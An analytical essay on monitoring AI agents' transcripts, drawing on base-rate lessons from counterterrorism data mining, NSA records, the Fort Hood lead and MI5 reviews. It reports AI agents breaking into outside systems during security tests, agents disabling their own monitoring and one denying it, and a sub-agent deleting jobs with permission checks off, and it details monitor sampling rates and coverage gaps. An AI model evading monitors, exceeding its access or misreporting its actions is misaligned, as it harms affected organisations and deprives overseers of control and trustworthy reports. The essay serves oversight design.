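After September 2001 the same argument entered a political dispute. Some officials hoped that software could find terrorists by searching everybody's purchases, travel and communications for suspicious patterns. Jeff Jonas, a scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this would fail. In an example they borrowed from the legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen, a 99 per cent accurate search for the September 2001 hijackers among nearly 300 million Americans flags about three million people.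 Investigating them all would be impossible, and trying would take agents away from better leads.

They also objected that there were too few similar attacks for a program to learn patterns from. Credit card companies train their software on thousands of known frauds a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years and differed in their planning. A program could therefore only look for unusual behaviour, and a terrorist could avoid notice by acting normally.

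Jonas and Harper also described how, shortly after the attacks, Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, searched its records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorism, including their ethnicity and religion. He eventually produced a list of 1,200 people, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper emphasised that more than 99 per cent of the list was wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how.

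Their point about hindsight is strong, since Asher made the list after the attacks and it is therefore poor evidence for data mining. But the low percentage of hijackers on the list is less damning than it sounds. Nineteen hijackers in a country of nearly 300 million people is about one in 15 million, and five on a list of 1,200 is one in 240. Before the attacks, such a list would have been an extraordinary lead, and the FBI could have checked 1,200 people. It was checking thousands of tips a month from the NSA. The number of false names would matter mainly for its effect on the innocent people, whom Asher had picked out partly for being Muslim.

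The US National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that automatically identifying terrorists was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal, because searching for unusual patterns would produce so many false leads that they were "likely to exhaust any reasonable limit on investigative or analytical resources." The council's committee included computer scientists, statisticians and a police chief.

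The committee still thought that mining data for patterns from past attacks could help analysts decide where to look, and that forcing terrorists to abandon methods they had already tried would be useful in itself. It also explained why data mining worked better for detecting card fraud. A card company has fairly complete records and often learns whether a suspicious payment was fraudulent. If it blocks a legitimate payment, it can usually correct the mistake by contacting the customer.

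### Ranking, known starting points and richer data

Supporters of data mining replied that critics had the wrong kind of system in mind. Taipale (2007) told the Senate that many people who complained about false positives had misunderstood the technology. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003) had already given the most detailed technical reply in *Information Awareness*. Their research received funding from the Pentagon's research agency, whose Total Information Awareness programme was the main target of the criticism, but they said they were not defending any particular system.

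Jensen and colleagues objected that the usual calculation assumed a program that looked at each person separately, once, and answered only yes or no. A real program could score each person, look at their connections, and then revise the score. They also found a mistake in one of the best-known criticisms. The Association for Computing Machinery had told Congress that even a 99.9 per cent accurate system could wrongly identify as many as three million people a year if it checked everybody monthly. This figure assumed that the system would misidentify different people each month. If it kept misidentifying the same people, the total could be as low as a tenth of that.

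The simulation contained 1,000 groups of five people, and each group had a 2 per cent chance of being a terrorist cell. Each person had links to four others, about half of them in the same group. The program first gave everybody an unreliable suspicion score, then replaced it with the average of their own score and their contacts' scores. This usually lowered the scores of innocent people who had scored highly by chance, because their contacts had low scores, and tended to raise the scores of low-scoring terrorists, because some of their contacts had high scores. The revised scores separated terrorists from innocent people better than the original scores did at every threshold.

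The researchers also tried looking up connections only around the 2 per cent of people with the highest initial scores. The program was less accurate than with full access, but it needed complete records for only about a tenth of the population.

The simulation does show that the simplest version of the base-rate argument is too sweeping, but not that the system would have found real terrorists. About one in fifty of the simulated people was a terrorist, while Jensen and colleagues thought that even an extremely high estimate for the United States was below one in 10,000. They also acknowledged that the method offers almost no advantage against someone working alone, and that terrorists could avoid contact with one another or create misleading connections. If the members of an innocent group shared some suspicious-looking feature, they could all receive high scores, and averaging would then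 reinforce the error.

In the example of the 1,000,000 transcripts, reviewers found so little because they picked fifty of about 10,000 flags at random. If the monitor ranked the flags by score, and half of the nine true flags were among the top fifty, reviewers would find four or five harmful transcripts a week without a second filter. Ranking works like a stricter threshold, and it helps only if harmful transcripts score higher than the most alarming harmless ones.

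Starting from a known lead raises the base rate. Suppose the company learns that one group of 10,000 transcripts contains five of the week's ten harmful ones, perhaps because the agents in that group had access to a sensitive system. If it runs the same monitor on that group alone, it will get about 100 false flags and four or five true ones, and fifty reviews a week will find about two harmful cases. Jonas and Harper favoured this kind of search, in which investigators begin with known suspects and follow their connections. Two of the September 2001 hijackers had been known suspects before the attacks. But a search that begins from a suspicion will miss whatever nobody suspected, including the other five harmful transcripts in this example.

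Richer data can also help if somebody knows which details separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Otherwise it can make things worse. The National Research Council noted that the more characteristics a program considers together, the more likely any given combination is to look unusual. Most people's travel and purchases are ordinary on their own, but one person's exact combination of travel, purchases, calls and bank transfers may be unlike anybody else's.

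### Common misconduct and rare sabotage

How serious the false-alarm problem is for AI agents depends on what the monitor is looking for, because some kinds of misconduct are common. In 2026 researchers had an AI model judge 8,600 real coding sessions by agents, and had another model challenge its findings of severe misconduct. In about 2 per cent of sessions, an agent had severely weakened a check on its own work without permission, for example by merging unreviewed code. In about 2 per cent, an agent had severely misrepresented its work, for example by claiming an approval that no reviewer had given.

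These rates may not apply elsewhere. Almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit rules for review, which gave agents more checks to evade. The cases also seem far from deliberate sabotage, since the agents often reasoned that skipping a check was practical for a small change.

The monitor from the example works well when misconduct is this common. The table shows what it would produce from 1,000,000 transcripts at different base rates, with recall still at 90 per cent and the false positive rate still at 1 per cent.

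| Harmful transcripts | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.009% |

At a base rate of 2 per cent, fifty random reviews would turn up about 32 real cases a week. That is enough to learn what usually goes wrong and change the model's training, so nobody needs to read the rest.

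A company that used one monitor for everything would have trouble finding sabotage. Suppose that 20,000 transcripts a week contain ordinary misconduct, ten contain sabotage, and the monitor flags 90% of each. The nine sabotage flags would be mixed in with 18,000 flags for ordinary misconduct and 9,800 false ones. Most of the flags would be correct, but reviewers who picked fifty a week at random would find sabotage about once every 62 weeks, compared with once every 22 weeks without the flags for ordinary misconduct.

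Moving the threshold would not fix this. A flagged transcript is worth reading if the chance that it is harmful, multiplied by the value of catching it, is greater than the value of the reviewer's time. When one kind of harm is 2,000 times rarer than another, the evidence in the transcript has to be about 2,000 times stronger to give the same chance of harm. A company should accept a much lower chance for sabotage, because a single case matters so much more, but the difference in value is unlikely to exactly cancel the difference in rarity. The company therefore needs separate scores and thresholds for the two, and probably needs to set aside reviewer time for each. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly recommend that companies monitor high-stakes uses of agents more heavily than routine ones such as summarising meeting notes.

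The low base rate also makes it hard to estimate how common sabotage is. If 2 per cent of transcripts contained misconduct, the monitor would flag about 2.8 per cent, which is roughly right. But it would flag about 1 per cent whether ten transcripts in a million contained sabotage or none did.

In other ways, AI companies are better placed than the counterterrorism analysts were. Jonas and Harper complained that there were too few attacks to learn from. This is less of a problem for AI companies because they can construct as many harmful transcripts as they like, although these may not resemble real ones. Reviewing a false alarm usually takes a few minutes of reading, and nobody has to interview an innocent person. Reviewers can often see what the agent actually did. In these respects, agent monitoring is closer to fraud detection, where automated searches have worked well, than to the search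 for terrorists.

Connections between agents' transcripts could also help. The incidents Anthropic investigated all happened in exercises built by one outside partner, and one incident consisted of four separate runs attacking the same target. A reviewer who finds one bad run therefore has good reason to check others from the same exercise. But the weaknesses that Jensen and colleagues described would remain. Thousands of harmless runs of one security exercise might all look suspicious for the same reason, and a single harmful run among ordinary work would not be connected to any other suspicious run.

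### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search for further break-ins is the largest published example of such a filter chain. It covered transcripts from security research, many other kinds of test, training environments and the logs of agents started by other agents. The first scan passed 9.2 million transcripts, 1.9 per cent of the total, to Claude for review. The search found nothing as severe as the four known incidents, which comprised seven runs.

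Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, far rarer than the ten in a million in the worked example. Even among the 9.2 million transcripts, the proportion was only one in 1.3 million. At fifty a week, reading them all would have taken about 3,500 years. An automated reviewer that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand would still have left staff with 9,200 to read. Reducing that to about ninety would have required a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the same rate Axelsson called for in his much smaller example.

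The seven known runs also provided a limited test of the search's recall. Claude picked out the Mythos 5 run, avoiding the mistake the offline monitor made with the same incident. But Anthropic designed the search after studying these incidents, so the search was likely to do well on them.

An earlier, much narrower search was more efficient. In July Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents. The base rate was thousands of times higher than in the later search because the company knew roughly where to look. It missed the fourth incident because it had left out the transcripts from a set of tests that also turned out to have internet access, so a better detector would not have found it.

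## What gets recorded and what is missed

The earliest break-in Anthropic found in 2026 happened in January. The company had the transcript all along, but nobody there knew what it contained until August. The NSA had similar trouble with its telephone records, and once had to delete hundreds of millions of them because it could not tell which ones it was allowed to keep.

### What the NSA did not know about its own database

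In January 2009 the Department of Justice told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that the NSA had been breaking the court's rules since 2006. Every day the NSA compared newly arrived telephone records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, and only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on that list had met the court's standard of reasonable, articulable suspicion. In a separate breach, thirty-one analysts had searched the records over five days in 2008 without realising it.

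That March, Judge Reggie Walton concluded that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For about six months afterward, the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it wanted to search. The agency explained that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked. It had no accurate account of what its software did with the call records it collected.

A much narrower programme replaced bulk collection in 2015, but the NSA still received more than 500 million call records under it in 2017. Early in 2018, NSA analysts noticed that telephone companies had sent some records the agency had no authority to receive. The agency could not separate these from the lawful ones, so in May it began deleting every call record it had obtained under the programme since 2015.

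The earlier database had also been less complete than people assumed. The Washington Post reported in February 2014 that the NSA was by then collecting less than 30 per cent of Americans' call records, largely because it had not kept up with the move to mobile phones. With most calls missing, a search that found no American contacts for a foreign plotter was much weaker evidence that there were none.

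An AI company doesn't need a court's permission to read its own agents' transcripts, so it is unlikely to have to delete data for the same reason the NSA did. But it can still lose track of which activity it records and which of its monitors are running.

### How much of its agents' work Anthropic reads

Anthropic published its sampling rates in its August 2026 risk report, and the blogger thezvi (2026) summarizes them in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The rates apply to individual steps in an agent's run and depend on the software running the agent and what the step might do. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only completions, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts and completions together.

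| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | Harmful steps needed for a 95% chance that it reads at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Completions | 100% | 1 |
| Other steps with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Completions | 5% | 59 |
| Steps that might take a consequential action, from the most common coding agent software | Prompts and completions | 25% | 11 |
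| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and completions | 0.2% | about 1,500 |
| All traffic | Prompts and completions | 0.02%, not consistently | about 15,000 |

The last column follows from the rates if the monitor picks steps independently at random. A monitor that reads a share s of the steps misses all k harmful ones with probability (1 − s)^k. If it reads 25 per cent of the steps, that probability falls below 5 per cent once there are 11 harmful steps.

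The 25 per cent rate understates the coverage of long runs. A prompt usually contains the earlier steps of the run, so a monitor that reads one late step also sees much of what came before. According to ai.rud.is, about half of the text from agent software reaches the prompt-reading monitor at some point. If an agent does something harmful and then takes ten more consequential steps, the monitor has eleven chances to see the harm and about a 96 per cent probability of doing so. That probability is 25 per cent if the harm occurs in the final step.

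Coverage also limits recall. A monitor that recognises 90 per cent of the harmful steps it reads, but reads only a quarter of them, will flag 22.5 per cent of all harmful steps. GovAI therefore recommends that companies report the share of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment, along with their test results.

These rates exclude some work. The monitors cover most but not all internal users. Anthropic leaves out some non-coding uses, though it logs most of that work. It also skips steps in which the model uses no tool, reasoning that they cannot be dangerous. thezvi objects that a model could use those steps to plan or to persuade the person it is working with. Planning seems less worrying because monitoring may reveal the plan when the agent acts on it. Persuasion is harder to catch because a person would then take the action instead of the agent.

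### The security tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own security tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' systems, the earliest in April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic initially managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

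Anthropic acknowledged in August that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The tests had seemed fairly safe because Anthropic and its partner, Irregular, believed the environments had no internet connection. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew until the July search.

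That search missed the January break-in. Anthropic, in a hurry to disclose the incidents, had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked one set of tests. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The company had evidently not kept a reliable list of which tests could reach the internet, though such a list would have been tiny compared with the transcripts.

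Network logs could also have exposed the problem. They record which outside computers a machine has contacted, and a machine in a sealed environment should contact almost none. A simple rule could therefore catch a violation without anyone having to judge what the model intended. Anthropic said both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. US Representative Greg Casar later asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before 23 July, and complained that it had not answered when he first asked.

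The technology news site The Next Web concluded that Anthropic and OpenAI had found agent breakouts through manual audits and outside researchers, and "not once by automated detection". This is a fair criticism of the companies' routine monitoring, but Anthropic's audits relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and the models could evidently find these incidents once somebody had told them where to look.

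The outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had made on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, a record that OpenAI did not control. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not publicly disclosed the episode. It is unclear from this how much the company already knew, so the wiki is weaker evidence of a monitoring failure than the break-ins.

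### The filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic has automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and that there were about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted them, often not very thoroughly.

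The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flags, just as they would have if there had been no misuse. Displaying the number of exchanges checked next to the number of flags would have shown that the filter was not working.

Because Anthropic had kept the conversations themselves, it could have Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. Sonnet marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and people deliberately testing the safeguards had produced another 378. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of the conversations contained information that could be used for harmful as well as legitimate purposes.

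The result is reassuring if Sonnet recognised the dangerous conversations among so many harmless ones. It is weaker evidence about the company's other controls. Anthropic thought the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it did not know about. Its February risk report did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk.

### Agents outside the monitoring

In another case there was no transcript to review, because Anthropic did not log the AI use of the employee involved. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with the usual permission checks turned off, and the monitors did not cover the sub-agents either. People found out because one of the sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs.

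ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record with which to confirm this. The company was also lucky in the kind of mistake the agent made. Engineers notice when their jobs disappear, but they might not have noticed if the agent had copied a file. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. Its offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all work on such clusters.

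Agents can also create gaps themselves. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two agents doing internal coding work had disabled or weakened the systems monitoring them. One then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that the company could not tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade monitoring.

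The answer matters a lot for how OpenAI trains its models, but less for how it keeps records. In either case, an agent could control whether its own work was monitored. The obvious precautions are to prevent agents from changing the monitoring settings and to have a separate system raise an alarm whenever an agent is running but no transcript is arriving.

Anthropic's monitoring has a similar weakness. The company acknowledges in its risk report that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps in coverage. The public version omits the details, partly to keep them out of future training data. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not mention these. That is mildly encouraging, though a model that intended to use a weakness would have reason not to mention it.

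### What a complete transcript leaves out

Even a complete transcript may not show why an agent acted. In July Anthropic said that its models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, as their written reasoning suggested. Anthropic later said that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' stated beliefs.

Anthropic had changed its mind partly because of an experiment. Researchers edited the transcript of Claude Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted the model from points in the middle. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its behaviour did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic could run this experiment because it had the full text of the run. A list of the model's actions would not have been enough to restart it from those points.

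### Keeping everything

The best argument for recording everything is that nobody knows in advance which records will matter. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI models search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". thezvi thinks the company is still some way from achieving this.

Keeping a transcript is much cheaper than having a capable model read it, so a company that cannot afford to have every transcript read can still store them all. The Next Web reports that OpenAI accepted a 20 per cent increase in computing for its new safety monitoring.

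The larger risk is to privacy and security. Anthropic's plan covers worrying behaviour by human insiders as well as by AI systems, so it would also put staff under closer surveillance. Transcripts also contain whatever data the agents handled. In one of the 2026 break-ins, Claude extracted passwords or similar credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of an outside company's data. Anthropic published only one of the transcripts, lightly redacted, and withheld the others to protect the affected organisations. A store of millions of transcripts would be valuable to a thief, and would become more valuable as records accumulated.

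Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for thirty days on its most capable models. An account may send many requests that look harmless separately but together amount to an attack. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has caught several attacks involving compromised accounts only by looking across many requests over time. Some customers have arrangements under which the company keeps nothing, and they would lose that protection.

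Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in and eleven to discover that the filters were off. Under a thirty-day retention limit, it would have lost the January transcript and most of the contractors' conversations before it knew it needed them. The NSA could keep telephone records for five years, which let it search much further back but also meant it held far more information about innocent people.

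A company could compromise by keeping full transcripts for a year or so, then keeping only a much smaller record, such as which systems each agent contacted and what permissions it had. The first scan in Anthropic's wider search looked for traces such as public web addresses, so a list of connections would have been enough for it, but Claude needed the full transcripts for its review. The smaller record is metadata, and the objections to the NSA's database show that people can find metadata intrusive too.

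### Reading a random sample

Random sampling takes little effort and works well for common faults. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts a week, and it reads a random 2,000 of them (0.2 per cent) and judges each one correctly. If 2 per cent of all transcripts contain ordinary misconduct, the sample will include about forty cases. The company could then estimate, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is between about 1.4 and 2.6 per cent. The estimate would be about as precise if the company read 2,000 out of a billion, because precision depends on how many transcripts it reads and hardly at all on how many exist.

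The chance of catching one particular event depends on the share of transcripts the company reads. If it reads a random sample of one in 500 each week, and a single transcript that week contains sabotage, it has a one in 500 chance of reading that transcript. Even if one transcript contained sabotage every week, the company would have only about a 10 per cent chance of reading any of them in a year.

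Finding no harmful transcripts in a sample does not rule out much. If a random sample of n transcripts contains none, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 2,000 transcripts the limit is 0.15 per cent, so there could still be up to 1,500 harmful transcripts a week. To rule out a rate above ten in a million, the company would have to read 300,000 transcripts and find no harmful ones.

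Sampling is more useful against a model that misbehaves repeatedly. Anthropic's risk report argues that a model would have to consider a serious attack many times before it succeeded, and that the company would probably catch it at least once. Copies of a model share the same training, so catching one is a warning about all of them, which is not true of human suspects. But the argument depends heavily on the sampling rate where the misbehaviour occurs. At 25 per cent, the monitor would very probably read at least one of eleven harmful steps, while at 0.2 per cent it might read none of several hundred.

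thezvi doubts that the company would notice, since it overlooked real break-ins until OpenAI's announcement sent it looking. The objection has less force for coding agents, which Anthropic monitors much more closely than it monitored the tests. It has considerable force for any activity that the company wrongly considers safe.

A random sample of such activity can help because the conditions that allow harm are often far more common than the harm. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's supposedly sealed tests could reach the internet. If the company checked 300 tests at random, it would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one with a connection, even if no model had yet misused it. But the reviewer would have to check for internet access. Anthropic's monitors look for a list of known dangers, including sabotage, deception of users and attempts to avoid oversight. thezvi suggests they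 also flag anything they cannot explain.

He also recommends giving every output, however harmless it looks, some random chance of review, so that a model could never be sure a particular step would go unreviewed. Sampling also intrudes less on privacy, since the company examines only a small share of what people and agents write.

### Concentrating on the riskiest work

According to AiNews, OpenAI began by monitoring its internal coding agents because they were highly capable and had unusual access. These agents could use some of the company's internal systems and read the code and documentation for their own safeguards. A company that decides what to monitor based on risk can leave most ordinary conversations unmonitored and use its computing power where an agent could do the most damage.

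Selecting transcripts by risk instead of at random can greatly increase the number of harmful ones a monitor reads. Suppose that ten of a company's 1,000,000 weekly transcripts are harmful, and that the company has the budget for its monitor to read 120,000. If the monitor reads a random sample, it will read about one of the ten. But suppose 100,000 of the transcripts come from agents with access to sensitive systems, and these include eight of the ten. If the monitor reads all of those and a random 20,000 of the rest, it will read about eight harmful transcripts a week.

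If the company has judged the risk badly, and the sensitive group contains only one of the ten harmful transcripts, the monitor will read about one harmful transcript a week, the same as with a random sample. The company does worse than random sampling only if the sensitive group contains less than its proportional share of them. If it contains none of the ten, the monitor would read a harmful transcript about once every four or five weeks.

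Anthropic came close to this last situation with its security tests, which it had monitored less closely than its coding agents because it thought the tests were sealed. It had made a similar mistake about the contractors' platforms. In both cases, the same error left people exposed to harm and led the company to monitor the activity less. A random sample of supposedly safe activity is therefore worth reviewing. It will rarely catch sabotage, but it could show the company that its risk ratings are wrong.

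Since the summer, Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of agents built on its most advanced models. It is also building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

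## How flagged cases are ranked, assigned and left waiting

A correct flag has no effect until someone acts on it. In January 2009 an FBI office sent another office a lead about an army officer who would kill thirteen people that November. The second office took 140 days to start work on the lead, then spent about four hours on it.

### The lead on Nidal Hasan

After the shooting at Fort Hood in Texas, the FBI's director asked William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, to investigate what the bureau had done. The Webster Commission interviewed everyone who had handled the case and repeated their searches on the FBI's computers.

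The FBI's San Diego office was investigating Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American-born preacher in Yemen who encouraged violence against the United States. One agent and one analyst read the messages that people sent him. Between 17 December 2008 and 16 June 2009 they reviewed 7,143 documents, an average of 65 to 70 each working day and as many as 132 in busy periods. The agent spent about three hours a day on this and the analyst about 40 per cent of his time. If the agent read everything on an average day, he had less than three minutes for each document. He also had to record several decisions about each one, such as whether it was pertinent and whether it needed translation.

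On 17 December Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, wrote to Aulaqi through the preacher's website. He asked whether Muslim soldiers who had killed fellow American soldiers would count as martyrs. The analyst showed the message to the agent, who marked it as interesting and asked military investigators in his office whether the sender was a soldier. At first they said he was not. On 7 January one of them found an officer of that name at an army hospital in Washington. The agent sent the FBI's Washington office a lead that included the first message and a milder one about Iran.

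FBI leads carried two labels. One set the urgency. An Immediate lead needed prompt action, a Priority lead needed action within 24 hours, and a Routine lead could be handled in turn. The other showed whether the receiving office had to act. The agent marked this lead Routine and Discretionary, which left Washington to decide whether to act on it. The commission thought this was reasonable under the rules, because the messages contained no overt threat. But the agent had used the same labels for every earlier lead about a person who had contacted Aulaqi, so Washington could not tell from the labels that this one was more worrying.

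A supervisor in Washington first read the lead around 25 February, nearly fifty days after it arrived. His office had been busy with threats to President Obama's inauguration, which may explain part of the delay. He assigned the lead to an investigator on loan from the Defense Department and left a paper copy on the man's chair. Informal FBI custom gave the investigator ninety days to finish the work. He read the lead on the ninetieth day, 27 May, and could not remember why he had waited.

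The investigator closed the case within four hours. He confirmed who Hasan was, found no link between Hasan's telephone number and any number of interest to the FBI, and read about 65 pages of army personnel records. The records contained praise for Hasan's research on Islam and military service and showed that the army had just promoted him to major. The investigator concluded that the messages were part of this research. He and his supervisor decided not to interview Hasan, partly because they feared revealing that the FBI could read Aulaqi's messages and partly because an interview might harm Hasan's career. The investigator had no access to local files in which Hasan's superiors ranked him in the bottom quarter of his peers and recorded putting him on probation.

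Washington replied that Hasan's messages had gone unanswered. By then Hasan had written to Aulaqi twelve more times and Aulaqi had replied twice. San Diego had read all fourteen messages but had not connected them to the lead. The San Diego agent thought Washington's work was "slim" and had a colleague ask why nobody had interviewed Hasan. Washington offered to look again if San Diego had more information or wanted something specific done. Neither office searched for more messages, and San Diego dropped the matter in mid-June. The army moved Hasan to Fort Hood in July, and he attacked soldiers there on 5 November. He had been due to go to Afghanistan that month.

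### Volume, software, assignment and judgement

The volume of documents helps explain why San Diego lost track of Hasan. Two people were reading everything, and nobody checked their decisions. The commission suspected from the delays that the Washington squad had too much to do, but could not establish this. The assessment took only four hours, so the lead must have waited because other work kept coming first or because nobody thought about it.

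The software made it easy to miss later messages. Until February 2009 the database had no tool for linking a new message to earlier ones, so a reader had to remember the sender, keep notes or run a search. The analyst kept a spreadsheet of people to watch for, but he left Hasan out because the lead seemed irrelevant to the investigation of Aulaqi. The investigator in Washington did not know that the database existed. Searching was also unreliable. When the commission searched the full text for Hasan's email address, it found only nine of the eighteen messages between the two men, although the address appeared in all of them. A search by participant found all eighteen. Some searches took more than twenty seconds or failed, and one agent told the commission that the slowness discouraged people from searching.

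The case also had no clear owner. By custom, the office that received a lead was responsible for it, but the FBI had no written rule. San Diego thought Hasan was Washington's responsibility, while Washington treated him as part of San Diego's investigation. Winter (2012), the commission's deputy chair, told Congress in *Lessons from Fort Hood* that the two offices had "effectively disowned responsibility for the lead". Washington gave the lead to a Defense Department employee, who could see military records that FBI agents could not but may have been too reluctant to trouble the army about one of its officers.

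Some of the decisions were poor even given what people knew at the time. The commission rejected the argument that an interview would have exposed the surveillance, because FBI agents often interview people without revealing why, and an agent could have asked Hasan about his research. The commission was more cautious about criticising how the San Diego office read individual messages. On 31 May Hasan wrote that a speaker's defence of suicide bombing seemed to make sense to him, and the agent marked the message "of no interest". The commission was inclined to disagree, but would not call the decision unreasonable without comparing it with those on nearly 20,000 other documents.

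The lack of an owner looks like the most damaging of these failures. Even with a heavy workload and bad software, a single search in May could have found the other messages, but each office left the search to the other. The Washington supervisor later said, with the benefit of hindsight, that he would have opened a preliminary investigation if he had seen them all. An investigation might still have found too little to stop Hasan. The commission read his surviving emails from the two weeks before the shooting and found no sign of an imminent attack. It declined to guess what would have happened if the FBI had acted differently.

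### What the commission recommended

The commission wanted a written rule making the receiving office responsible for a lead, and a set procedure for taking disagreements to more senior staff. It also wanted supervisors to assign routine terrorism leads within two weeks, investigators to finish within ninety days, and headquarters to check that both deadlines were met. Any investigation of a suspect, it said, should be led by someone from outside the suspect's own department.

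For large collections of messages, the commission recommended software that could group documents by meaning instead of exact wording. It also proposed two teams of readers, one to handle the daily flow and another to look back over the whole collection for patterns. Managers would test samples of the readers' decisions.

The FBI had already made some changes, and the commission considered how each would have affected the Hasan case. In March 2010 the bureau abolished Discretionary leads, so an office had to act on every lead that was not purely for information. The commission and the staff involved agreed that the Washington office would still have acted exactly as it did. New software that linked related emails automatically would have missed Hasan's first seven messages, because he had sent them through a form on Aulaqi's website.

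A checklist of the minimum work for a terrorism assessment looked more promising. It required a search of the message database whenever a suspect might have emailed the subject of another investigation. The FBI sent it to field offices in September 2009, but it did not take effect until ten days after the shooting. The commission thought it could have made a significant difference.

The commission was wary of relying on deadlines alone, because the investigator in Washington had met his. Tighter deadlines could also leave busy people too little time to do the work properly.

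### Suspects whom MI5 already knew

Between March and June 2017, terrorists killed 36 people in four attacks in London and Manchester. MI5 and the police reviewed their own handling of the intelligence, and the government asked David Anderson, who had examined its bulk powers a year earlier, to assess the reviews. MI5 was then running well over 500 live operations involving about 3,000 people, and had closed its cases on more than 20,000 others (Anderson, 2017, *Attacks in London and Manchester*). Three of the six attackers were in these two groups. Khuram Butt, one of the London Bridge attackers, was under active investigation, and MI5 had closed its cases on Khalid Masood, the Westminster attacker, and Salman Abedi, the Manchester bomber.

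On these figures, about one in 3,000 active suspects and one in 10,000 former suspects took part in the attacks. An active suspect was roughly three times as likely to be an attacker, but two of the three people involved were former suspects because there were so many more former suspects. Three people are too few for a reliable estimate. The comparison also probably understates how well MI5 ranked its suspects, because it leaves out the seven plots that investigators stopped between the Westminster attack and November.

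A better queue would not have helped in every case. Amber Rudd, then the home secretary, told Parliament in her *Statement on reviews into the attacks in Manchester and London* (2017) that neither MI5 nor the police had any reason to anticipate Masood's attack. Priorities mattered more in Butt's case. According to evidence at the later inquests into the London Bridge deaths, MI5 twice suspended its investigation of him to free staff for more urgent work.

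A computerised check of MI5's closed cases had flagged Abedi as one of a small number of people who deserved another look. MI5 had arranged to discuss them on 31 May, nine days after he killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. It had also received intelligence about him in early 2017 but had not recognised its importance. Anderson thought the attack might conceivably have been averted "had the cards fallen differently". According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack 'could have been stopped'*, he also wrote that nobody could know whether reopening the case would have stopped Abedi, and that MI5 thought it would not have.

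The public inquiry into the bombing was more critical in 2023. Its chairman, John Saunders, found that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to take action that might have prevented the attack. An MI5 officer thought one piece of intelligence about Abedi might be a national security concern, but did not discuss it with colleagues straight away or write it up the same day. This delay came before the information reached the people who would have decided what to do with it.

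Police Professional's *Anderson review* reports Anderson's warning about the risk from the 20,000 closed cases. MI5 could not watch everyone in those cases, so it needed a low-effort way to notice when one of them became more dangerous, and enough staff to follow up promptly.

### How a backlog grows

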